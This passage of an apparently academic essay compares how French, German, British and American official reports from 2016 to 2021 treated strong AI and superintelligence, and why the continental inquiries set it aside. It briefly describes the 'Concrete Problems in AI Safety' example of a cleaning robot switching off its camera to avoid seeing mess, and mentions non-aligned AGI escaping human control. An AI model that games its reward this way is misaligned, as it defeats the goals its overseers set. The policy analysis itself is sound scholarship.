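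The Lords came closer to Villani's position. According to their summary, many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". They had discussed superintelligent machines but believed that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The word "real" turns a choice of topic into a judgement that the other risks are not real, or at least not worth much attention. The summary gives no argument for this and doesn't name whoever had raised the subject of superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a comment published the next day by the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, objected to this omission and cited Hawking, who had died the month before.

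By contrast, the British government stated in a 2021 strategy that it "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the unforeseeable changes such AI would bring. A non-aligned system pursues aims that differ from what people want. The government was acknowledging in its own name a danger that Hawking, Russell and Bostrom had described. The strategy has no witness list, so readers can't tell from it who persuaded the ministers.

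### What each text wanted the government to do

The White House report advises that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". The council's reason had little to do with whether the concerns were justified, although the sentence on its own looks like the most complete dismissal in any of the texts. The council argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near and medium term whether the concerns were valid or not. In its view, the best preparation for speculative risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, while paying for research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

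This is a good argument if the two sets of policies are the same, and for research they largely were. The council's chapter on safety summarized *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper's first author, Dario Amodei, had spoken at one of the council's workshops and later became head of Anthropic. Its main example is a cleaning robot. If the designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own camera. If they want it to finish quickly, it might knock over a vase on the way. A manufacturer has to solve these problems to sell the robot, and they are also small versions of the problems Bostrom had listed, so money spent on them is useful whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

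The argument is weaker for other kinds of policy. A government that expected general AI might negotiate international limits or require companies to report on their most capable systems before release, which would make little sense for a system as limited as a cleaning robot.

The council itself recommended something that only makes sense if general AI might arrive. It wanted officials to keep a list of milestones and report regularly to senior members of the administration. They should watch other countries too, and companies should tell the government when a milestone was likely to be close. Researchers had suggested three kinds of milestone:

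1. **Broader tasks.** One system handles a wider range of loosely defined jobs, such as all the housework that a person can do.
2. **Unified methods.** One technique does what previously needed several.
3. **Specific obstacles.** Researchers solve a known problem such as transfer learning, in which a program that has learned to translate English into Spanish can quickly pick up Chinese to French, or poetry in Russian.

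GPT-3's range of skills arguably met much of the second and third kinds in 2020, so an official with this list would have had reason to revisit the forecast. The German passage has no such list. MIRI called the American report very promising, though it had good reason to object to the phrase "little impact on current policy". It also reprinted an interview in which Obama told *Wired* that general AI was still a reasonably long way off, but that there was "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show it coming.

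The Commons committee thought it too soon for rules covering the whole field. It recommended a permanent Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would examine "recent and potential developments" and advise on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". That remit could have included general AI, and the reference to limits is stronger than anything in the French or German passages. But the MPs based the recommendation on bias, privacy, transparency and similar problems, so whether the commission studied general AI would have depended on its members' interest. Villani's proposed ethics committee would also have been free to choose whether to study it.

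In its 2021 AI strategy, the British government promised to monitor progress in AI more closely and to assess its long-term safety risks. It also wanted to work with security bodies and leading researchers on preventing catastrophes. These are commitments to study AI and its risks, and the strategy contains no rules for developers of general AI.

### Tone and policy consequence

A text's tone is how it describes the subject, for example as a myth, a fantasy, something unlikely or a serious possibility. Its policy consequence is what it recommends doing about the subject, which can be nothing, monitoring, research or direct action such as regulation. The table shows why inferring one from the other, as people often do, is unreliable. Its entries for the French and German reports cover the passages on strong AI and the singularity, and its entry for the Lords report covers the summary and definition.

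| Text | Possible? | When? | Dangerous? | Tone | Policy consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, October 2016 | Disputed | No date | Quotes a warning without comment | Neutral | None specific; a commission that could take it up |
| National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | Treated as possible; explosion uncertain | Not for decades | Possibly, but speculative | Sceptical | Monitoring and research |
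| Villani report, March 2018 | Singularity a "myth" | Human-like weapons "distant" | Not discussed | Dismissive | None |
| House of Lords committee, April 2018 | No clear answer | Little progress so far | Fears out of proportion | Politely dismissive | None |
| German study commission, October 2020 | Disputed | Very unlikely soon | Not discussed | Neutral | None |
| UK National AI Strategy, September 2021 | Treated as possible | No date | Yes, a serious risk | Serious | Monitoring and assessment |

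The White House and the German commission both thought human-level AI would not come soon, and both concentrated on systems already in use. The German text treats the idea of human-level AI more courteously but recommends no action on it. The American text has a harsher sentence about policy, but it also says what officials should watch for, which makes it more useful to someone worried about general AI.

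The 2021 strategy is the only one of the six with a serious tone, but in practice it called for much the same as the sceptical White House had five years earlier. The change of tone still helps civil servants who want money for safety research, because they can quote a sentence in which their own government takes the risk seriously, whereas one about "little impact" would not help them much.

Tone can also vary within one institution. When the Commons report came out, the committee's interim chair, Tania Mathias, told the press that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars* (Wired-Gov, *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot*, 2016), although her committee had just quoted Hawking's warning against dismissing the subject as science fiction. The press release is much closer in tone to Villani than the report is.

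### Differences in date, author and purpose

Of the British and American texts, the Lords report is the best match for the continental inquiries. It was written at almost the same time as Villani's report, had a similarly wide brief, and also advised a government rather than speaking for it. It sets superintelligence aside about as quickly, too. Its phrase "out of kilter with reality" is politer than Villani's "myth", and it defines general AI, which his report doesn't, but a reader who wanted to know whether to worry would learn about as much from either. On this comparison, the supposed gap between Britain and France is mostly a difference in tone.

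The German report is harder to match with a British or American text because none in the group dates from 2020. Its position on whether strong AI is possible resembles that of the Commons report, and its position on timing resembles that of the White House report.

The 2021 strategy provides most of the evidence for a more serious British attitude, but it is the text least comparable to the French and German inquiries. Ministers issued it almost a year after the German commission finished and more than a year after GPT-3. A government can also commit itself in a way that a parliamentary inquiry can't. The strategy shows that a European government could write about non-aligned general AI without embarrassment in 2021, but not that British politicians had thought this way in 2018. The Lords report suggests that many hadn't.

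The comparison also depends on which American text is used. The council wrote for an administration that left office three months later, and President Trump's executive order on AI of February 2019 doesn't mention general AI. If the table had used that order, the American entry would have recorded no mention of the subject. The omission means little, because the order is short and deals mainly with research and competitiveness, but it does show that one report can't represent a whole country's position.

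The House of Lords has since given the subject much more attention. In 2018, its committee gave superintelligent machines half a sentence and placed them outside the range of real risks. In January 2026, the House held a whole debate on them at the request of Lord Hunt. In *Superintelligent AI Debate*, Tarassenko (2026) defined the term using a Google DeepMind scale that ranks AI in five levels against human abilities.

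## Why the two inquiries gave the subject so little room

Neither inquiry fully explained why it spent so few lines on strong AI and the singularity. The German commission came closest on page 50, where it used the word "therefore" to link its focus on weak AI to a forecast. Villani hinted at a reason by describing his report as advice for action. Any fuller explanation has to draw on the circumstances of the inquiries.

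The table lists six possible explanations, which can all be partly true. A causal claim counts as documented if the authors gave the reason themselves or made the connection in writing, and as inference if the circumstances fit but nobody wrote that they mattered.

| Explanation | What we would expect to find if it is right | Basis for the causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| The brief called for usable advice | Other inquiries with practical briefs also set strong AI aside | Partly documented in France, inference in Germany |
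| The experts worked on present systems or their social effects | The subject gets more room where a specialist in long-term risk took part | Inference |
| The singularity looked like a Silicon Valley story that threatened European independence | Dismissals appear next to complaints about American power | Documented in France, inference in Germany |
| Strong AI had to be conscious | Definitions mention consciousness, and authors who use them leave the subject to philosophers | Inference |
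| France and Germany had no institutes like those in Oxford and Cambridge | British texts give the subject more room than continental ones | Inference |
| Most AI researchers thought human-level AI distant | Texts from every country put it far off | Documented in Germany, partly in France |

### The brief and the time horizon

Both inquiries had to produce advice that a government could use. Green members of the Bundestag argued, in the preface to questions that the Bundesregierung answered in 2020, that a study commission has an effect only if the government examines its recommendations carefully and carries them out promptly where it can, particularly when the technology moves as fast as AI. A ministry would have struggled to carry out a recommendation about strong AI, because nobody knew how to build it.

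The commission also had plenty to do on the AI systems of the day. The Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz's *Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020) reports that 6% of German companies used AI in 2020 and another 22% were testing it or at an even earlier stage. In this summary, a project group of the commission thought that AI was changing too fast, and had too many uses, for lawmakers to do more than set the essential framework. Since the group doubted that the law could keep up with existing software, it was unlikely to propose rules for hypothetical machines.

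Habit may also have played a part. In *KI-Systeme* (December 2021), Humm, Lingner and two co-editors, who work in technology assessment, introduced a special issue on AI. It included an article by Christian Vater and Eckhard Geitz on how earlier Bundestag study commissions had treated AI and digitalization. According to the editors' summary, the way those commissions presented AI many years ago still shapes German debates. A new commission may therefore have taken its questions as well as its format from earlier ones, though the summary doesn't connect this with strong AI.

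The brief is a good explanation for the short treatment but a poor one for the complete lack of follow-up. The German brief covered future effects as well as existing ones, and the commission's business group described Germany in 2030. Villani's report included two science fiction stories. The American council had at least as practical a task in 2016, yet it listed milestones for officials to watch. A practical brief also didn't require calling the singularity a myth, since the inquiries could have said it was outside their scope.

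The documents only partly support a link between the inquiries' purposes and how little room they gave the subject. In his foreword, Villani connects the content of his report to its purpose but doesn't mention strong AI. On page 50, the German commission gives a forecast as its reason for giving the subject little room and doesn't refer to its brief.

### The experts' fields

There is only thin evidence that the experts' specialities decided how much room the subject got. The Villani mission heard Stuart Russell among 415 people, and its report still uses the word "myth". The House of Commons committee heard one specialist among 12 witnesses, and its report quotes a serious warning but recommends nothing specific. The White House received submissions from several people who worked on the problem, and its report has the most detailed treatment of the three. The reports do fall in the order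 we would expect if specialists made a difference, but three cases are too few to show much, particularly as the White House also had a large civil service to draw on.

The membership of the inquiries may have reflected their priorities as well as shaped them. The party groups in the Bundestag had already set the commission's subject when they chose its experts, and Villani decided whom to invite. People planning a report on jobs and data will look for experts in those fields.

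The explanation fits Germany better than France. A specialist in long-term risk among the German inquiry's 19 experts would probably have written at least a paragraph on the subject in a dissenting vote, an option French witnesses did not have.

Villani is unlikely to have given strong AI so little room out of ignorance. He wrote in his foreword that he had discovered AI as a teenager in the 1980s, through the books of Douglas Hofstadter, whose best-known book is about how a mind could arise from parts that follow mechanical rules. Villani had therefore known the question behind strong AI for some thirty years. The mission may have given it little room because no one kept raising it with him.

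### A story from Silicon Valley

Villani's introduction moves within a few lines from the "myth of Singularity" to California's dominance, so in the French case the text itself links the two. His use of other people's statements supports this reading. He cited Barack Obama's October 2016 interview with *Wired* as evidence that Obama saw American AI as a tool of soft power, but left out Obama's comments in the same interview on general AI and the benchmarks that might show it was coming. He also quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Villani was interested in what both presidents revealed about power between states.

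The worry about dependence was also older than the debate about superintelligence. Villani took the word "cybercolonies" from a report that the senator Catherine Morin-Desailly wrote in 2013, a year before Bostrom's book appeared. French politicians already had a story about American technology companies and European weakness, and the dates suggest that the singularity was easy to fit into it.

Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, studied this kind of official writing more systematically. They compared national AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany, with the Villani report among the French documents. They read the documents closely, grouped the recurring themes, and worked out how the themes combine into an argument:

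1. AI is a historic break that will come whatever anyone does.
2. A country that falls behind will lose prosperity and security.
3. The outcome is uncertain, with great hopes on one side and great fears on the other.
4. National leaders must therefore step in and guide the country.

They found this argument in all four countries, though the futures built on it differ. The French documents promise a humanist AI, and the German ones stress manufacturing and constitutional values. The American documents of the Trump years are about free enterprise, while the Chinese ones are about social order. On their reading, Villani's own report also presents AI as inevitable, which is slightly at odds with his complaint about Californian determinism.

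One reason the singularity was of little use to the two inquiries may be that a revolution that might come in 2060 does little to help a president who wants money and laws this year. Macron told the summit at the Collège de France that the revolution "will not happen in 50 or 60 years", because it was already happening.

Bareis and Katzenbach also offer a more generous reading of the word "myth". They follow the communication scholar Vincent Mosco, for whom myths are "neither true nor false, but living or dead". On this view, the important questions are why people need the story and what they do with it. Their own example is general AI, whose arrival always seems imminent. If Villani meant "myth" in this sense, he made no claim about whether a singularity is possible. But nothing in his introduction points to Mosco, and most readers will take a myth to be something untrue.

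Their study can't show that fear for European independence made anyone dismiss the singularity, because they looked for shared narratives and didn't trace causes. Their German documents are also all government papers, so the study commission's report isn't among them. They even give a reason to expect the opposite, arguing that a bleak forecast lets leaders appear as rescuers and makes unpopular decisions easier to justify. A French politician who distrusted California could have warned that American firms were building machines nobody could control, and that only Europe would stop them.

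Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published after the British government set up its frontier AI taskforce, complains that political energy in the United States, Britain and the EU is focused on "future, speculative systems". It argues that stories about superintelligence are deliberately used for political ends, which is close to Villani's suspicion. The essay also shows that a person can share his worry about power and still see that governments take superintelligence very seriously.

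The fear of dependence explains much of Villani's tone but very little of the German text. The Christian Democrats clearly felt the pressure of competition, since they wanted "innovation leadership", but the passage on page 50 doesn't mention California, American firms or a myth.

### Whether strong AI had to be conscious

An inquiry that took "strong AI" to mean a conscious system could have left the subject to philosophers and returned to data protection. But nobody has to drop the subject because of such a definition. Plattform Lernende Systeme included consciousness in its description of strong AI in 2025, and still discussed how to prevent an AGI from becoming independent.

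The definitions of strong AI in the documents closest to the two inquiries refer to human abilities and do not mention consciousness. The Villani mission's companion paper refers to matching human capabilities, and page 50 of the German report refers to human abilities. In its AI strategy of November 2018, the German government described strong AI as the idea that AI systems can match or surpass people's intellectual skills.

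Humm, Buxmann and Schmidt (2022), in *Grundlagen und Anwendungen von KI*, defined strong AI differently again, as a system that develops itself further, independently of people, beyond the purpose it was built for. This is closer to I. J. Good's self-improving machine than to Searle's conscious one, yet they were among the firmest German sceptics. The pattern is almost the reverse of what we would expect if authors had set strong AI aside because they defined it as requiring consciousness. Several set it aside without requiring consciousness, while the platform, which did require it, discussed the subject at some length.

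The underlying dispute was real, however. Seth Baum, who runs an American institute for research on catastrophic risks, described it in a 2018 paper reprinted in Logan and Braga's collection *AI and the Singularity* (2020). In his account, some authors side with Searle, while others reply that what matters is what a computer can do to the world. Baum pointed out that one side must be wrong, but didn't try to settle which.

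Logan and Braga are sceptics themselves. They object that believers in the singularity ignore much of human intelligence, including curiosity, wisdom and humour. They cite a case in which a glitch caused an automated program to miss a gravitational wave signal at one detector, and the scientist Reed Essick found it by going through the data himself. They conclude that AI alone "will never entirely replace human intelligence", but one program's mistake is no evidence of a limit on all future programs.

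The timing is wrong for this explanation too. Villani relied on consciousness only after ChatGPT had undermined his mission's chatbot test, and the German Ethics Council published its view of human reason in 2023, after both inquiries had ended. Some people later used consciousness to defend their doubts, but there is little sign that it kept strong AI out of the two reports.

### The missing institutes

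Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute from 2005, and Cambridge the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk from 2012. Neither France nor Germany had a similar centre of comparable reputation. This difference could easily matter, because people at such institutes send evidence to committees, answer MPs' questions and are easy to find when a clerk needs a witness. The Commons inquiry of 2016, for example, received evidence from both institutes.

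But the institutes were still in Britain in 2018, when the House of Lords committee gave superintelligent machines half a sentence in its summary, so having them in the country clearly wasn't enough to get the subject more attention.

The subject did not need a French or German counterpart to Oxford to reach continental politics. A draft of the European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) contained a recital that AI could surpass human intellect "within the space of a few decades" and, if nobody prepared for this, threaten human control over AI and perhaps the survival of the species. Members adopted the final resolution about seven months before Villani started work.

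The ideas had reached continental Europe. Bostrom's book came out in German in 2014, and Humm and colleagues cite that edition when rejecting his forecast. Baum cited a survey that found 45 projects around the world to build general AI. One of the largest was continental Europe's Human Brain Project, which had $1 billion in EU funding. The project didn't describe its work as general AI, but the survey included it because simulating a brain is one possible way to build it.

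Germany also had its own experts on the future of technology, in the field of technology assessment. Researchers at Oxford asked what would happen if the builders of general AI succeeded, whereas Humm and Lingner wrote that the first task of technology assessment is to turn exaggerated public hopes and fears about AI into sober, realistic ones. A German commission that consulted this field would probably have heard reasons to worry less about strong AI. So the kind of institution a country has for studying future technology may matter more than whether it has one, although no document shows that this influenced the commission.

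### What AI researchers believed

From 2016 to 2020, official texts in all four countries described human-level AI as distant or reported little progress towards it. Only a shared cause explains this well, and the obvious candidate is the views of AI researchers, who read the same journals everywhere.

The documents also provide some support for this. Villani appealed to unnamed experts, and the German commission reported a view without identifying who held it. The commission gave this view as its reason for focusing on weak AI, the clearest causal statement in either report.

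Researchers' views are less clear than either report suggests. Humm and colleagues claimed that very few AI researchers and practitioners expected strong AI in the foreseeable future, but cited no survey for it. Their claim can be reconciled with Müller and Bostrom's survey, although half of its respondents, probably an optimistic sample, saw at least an even chance of general AI by 2040. A researcher who saw an even chance by 2040 could honestly have said in 2018 that they didn't expect it in the foreseeable future. A government plans pensions and power stations over longer periods than that, so it might reasonably draw a different conclusion from the same opinion.

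Researchers had another reason to be cautious. Early AI researchers had made grand promises, broken them and lost funding. In 1973, the critical Lighthill report prompted Britain's science funding council to slash its support for AI. Researchers call such periods of reduced funding "AI winters". After the later winter of the 1980s and 1990s, many avoided talk of superintelligence, partly because it had proved so hard to build and partly because another disappointment might bring another winter. Humm and colleagues openly compared the public excitement about strong AI with the earlier hype and thought it quite possible that history would repeat itself.

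The researchers' honest estimate and their professional interest both favoured modest claims, and a member of parliament who asked them for advice couldn't easily tell the two apart.

Researchers' opinions best explain why both inquiries thought human-level AI was distant, but they don't explain why both said little more about it. The White House council shared this view and still called for monitoring. The British government also called for monitoring in 2021, without claiming that general AI was near.

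### Doubt that serves a purpose

Baum's second 2018 paper in Logan and Braga's collection discusses how people can use doubt about superintelligence as a political tool. He called scepticism "politicized" when people express it in public for a purpose other than understanding the subject better. The classic case is the tobacco industry, which insisted from the 1950s onwards that the link between smoking and cancer was unproven, because an unproven risk is hard to regulate.

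Baum found nothing on that scale for superintelligence. He saw hints of it among academics who wanted to protect their field, company leaders who wanted to avoid regulation, and public intellectuals with a favourite story about human progress. He also thought companies might do the opposite and express concern about superintelligence to look responsible, much as polluters advertise their concern for the environment. So Villani was right to be suspicious of industry, but we can't tell from that whether a company would gain more by raising fears about superintelligence or by calming them.

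Neither inquiry set out to mislead the public about the dangers of AI, but both had stated aims that a calmer public would serve. Villani worried that fear was keeping small firms from buying AI, and in his introduction he wanted the media to help demystify it. The German commission wanted to promote acceptance. A chapter on how machines might escape human control would not have helped with either aim.

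Under Baum's definition, doubts voiced partly to reassure customers are partly political. The aims are documented, but it is an inference that they shortened the discussion of strong AI. The inference is weaker for Germany, because the wording on page 50 is dry and does not reassure any particular group. Baum added that politically useful doubts can still be correct.

In his paper on misinformation, Baum also distinguishes statements about superintelligence that are clearly false from those that may turn out false but can't yet be judged. His example of the first kind is the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build general AI, when there were dozens, including one at Pinker's own university. The claim that the singularity is a myth and the forecast on page 50 both belong to the second kind, so it would be unfair to accuse either inquiry of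 misinformation. Baum thought that unresolved claims called for more careful analysis and basic research, which is roughly what both reports lacked.

### The case for setting the subject aside

Even a well-informed inquiry might have decided not to examine strong AI, because parliaments have limited time and attention to one danger usually comes at the expense of another. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that the risks of AI, and the policies to deal with them, are often "more evolutionary than revolutionary". If he is right, governments do better to extend existing rules than to prepare for a machine unlike any other.

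The German technology assessment researchers showed what such an inquiry could do with its time. Humm and Lingner described risks that grow directly out of the benefits:

- **Medicine.** Software that detects tumours well may lead younger doctors to trust it blindly, and they may slowly lose the skill to notice its mistakes.
- **Driving.** Automated cars might cause fewer accidents on average, but attackers could disable a great many of them at once. Cheap and easy rides could also increase traffic and pollution.
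- **Finance.** Trading programs can copy one another's errors and drive prices in directions that nobody predicted.

A legislator can do something about each of these, for example by requiring doctors to practise without the software. It is much harder to say what the Bundestag should have done about superintelligence in 2020.

The sceptics could also point to the field's poor record of forecasts. Humm and Lingner recalled that Herbert Simon had predicted in 1965 machines capable of any work a man can do, and that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, had said in 1970 that within ten years computers wouldn't even keep us as pets. Neither prediction had come close to coming true. The editors knew of no evidence that strong AI is possible. They thought it was out of reach in any case, and that only the imitations of intelligence were getting better.

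This argument is serious but proves less than it seems to. Failed predictions are a reason to distrust confident claims about timing, including claims that something won't happen soon. Nobody can demonstrate a technology before it exists, so the lack of evidence in 2021 that strong AI is possible was to be expected, whether or not someone would later build it. A good enough imitation can do the work of the original, which is what matters for jobs and control. The editors also grouped Kurzweil, who promised a very long life, with Bostrom and Hawking, who warned of disaster, though his promise and their warnings needed different answers.

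Humm and colleagues also described existing systems in a way that was true of self-driving cars but fit GPT-3 poorly. They wrote that engineers had built every existing AI application for one purpose, and that a self-driving car would never learn chess on its own.

A reasoned decision about priorities has to consider how likely something is, how bad it would be and what preparing for it would require. The White House council came closest to doing this when it argued that worries about superintelligence made almost no difference to which near-term policies were best. Villani didn't estimate how likely a singularity was, and the German commission gave a vague estimate for human-like AI. Neither discussed the possible damage or what a modest precaution would require, such as asking someone to review the forecast every two years. They may have made the right choice about how to use their time,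 but they didn't give readers enough information to check it.
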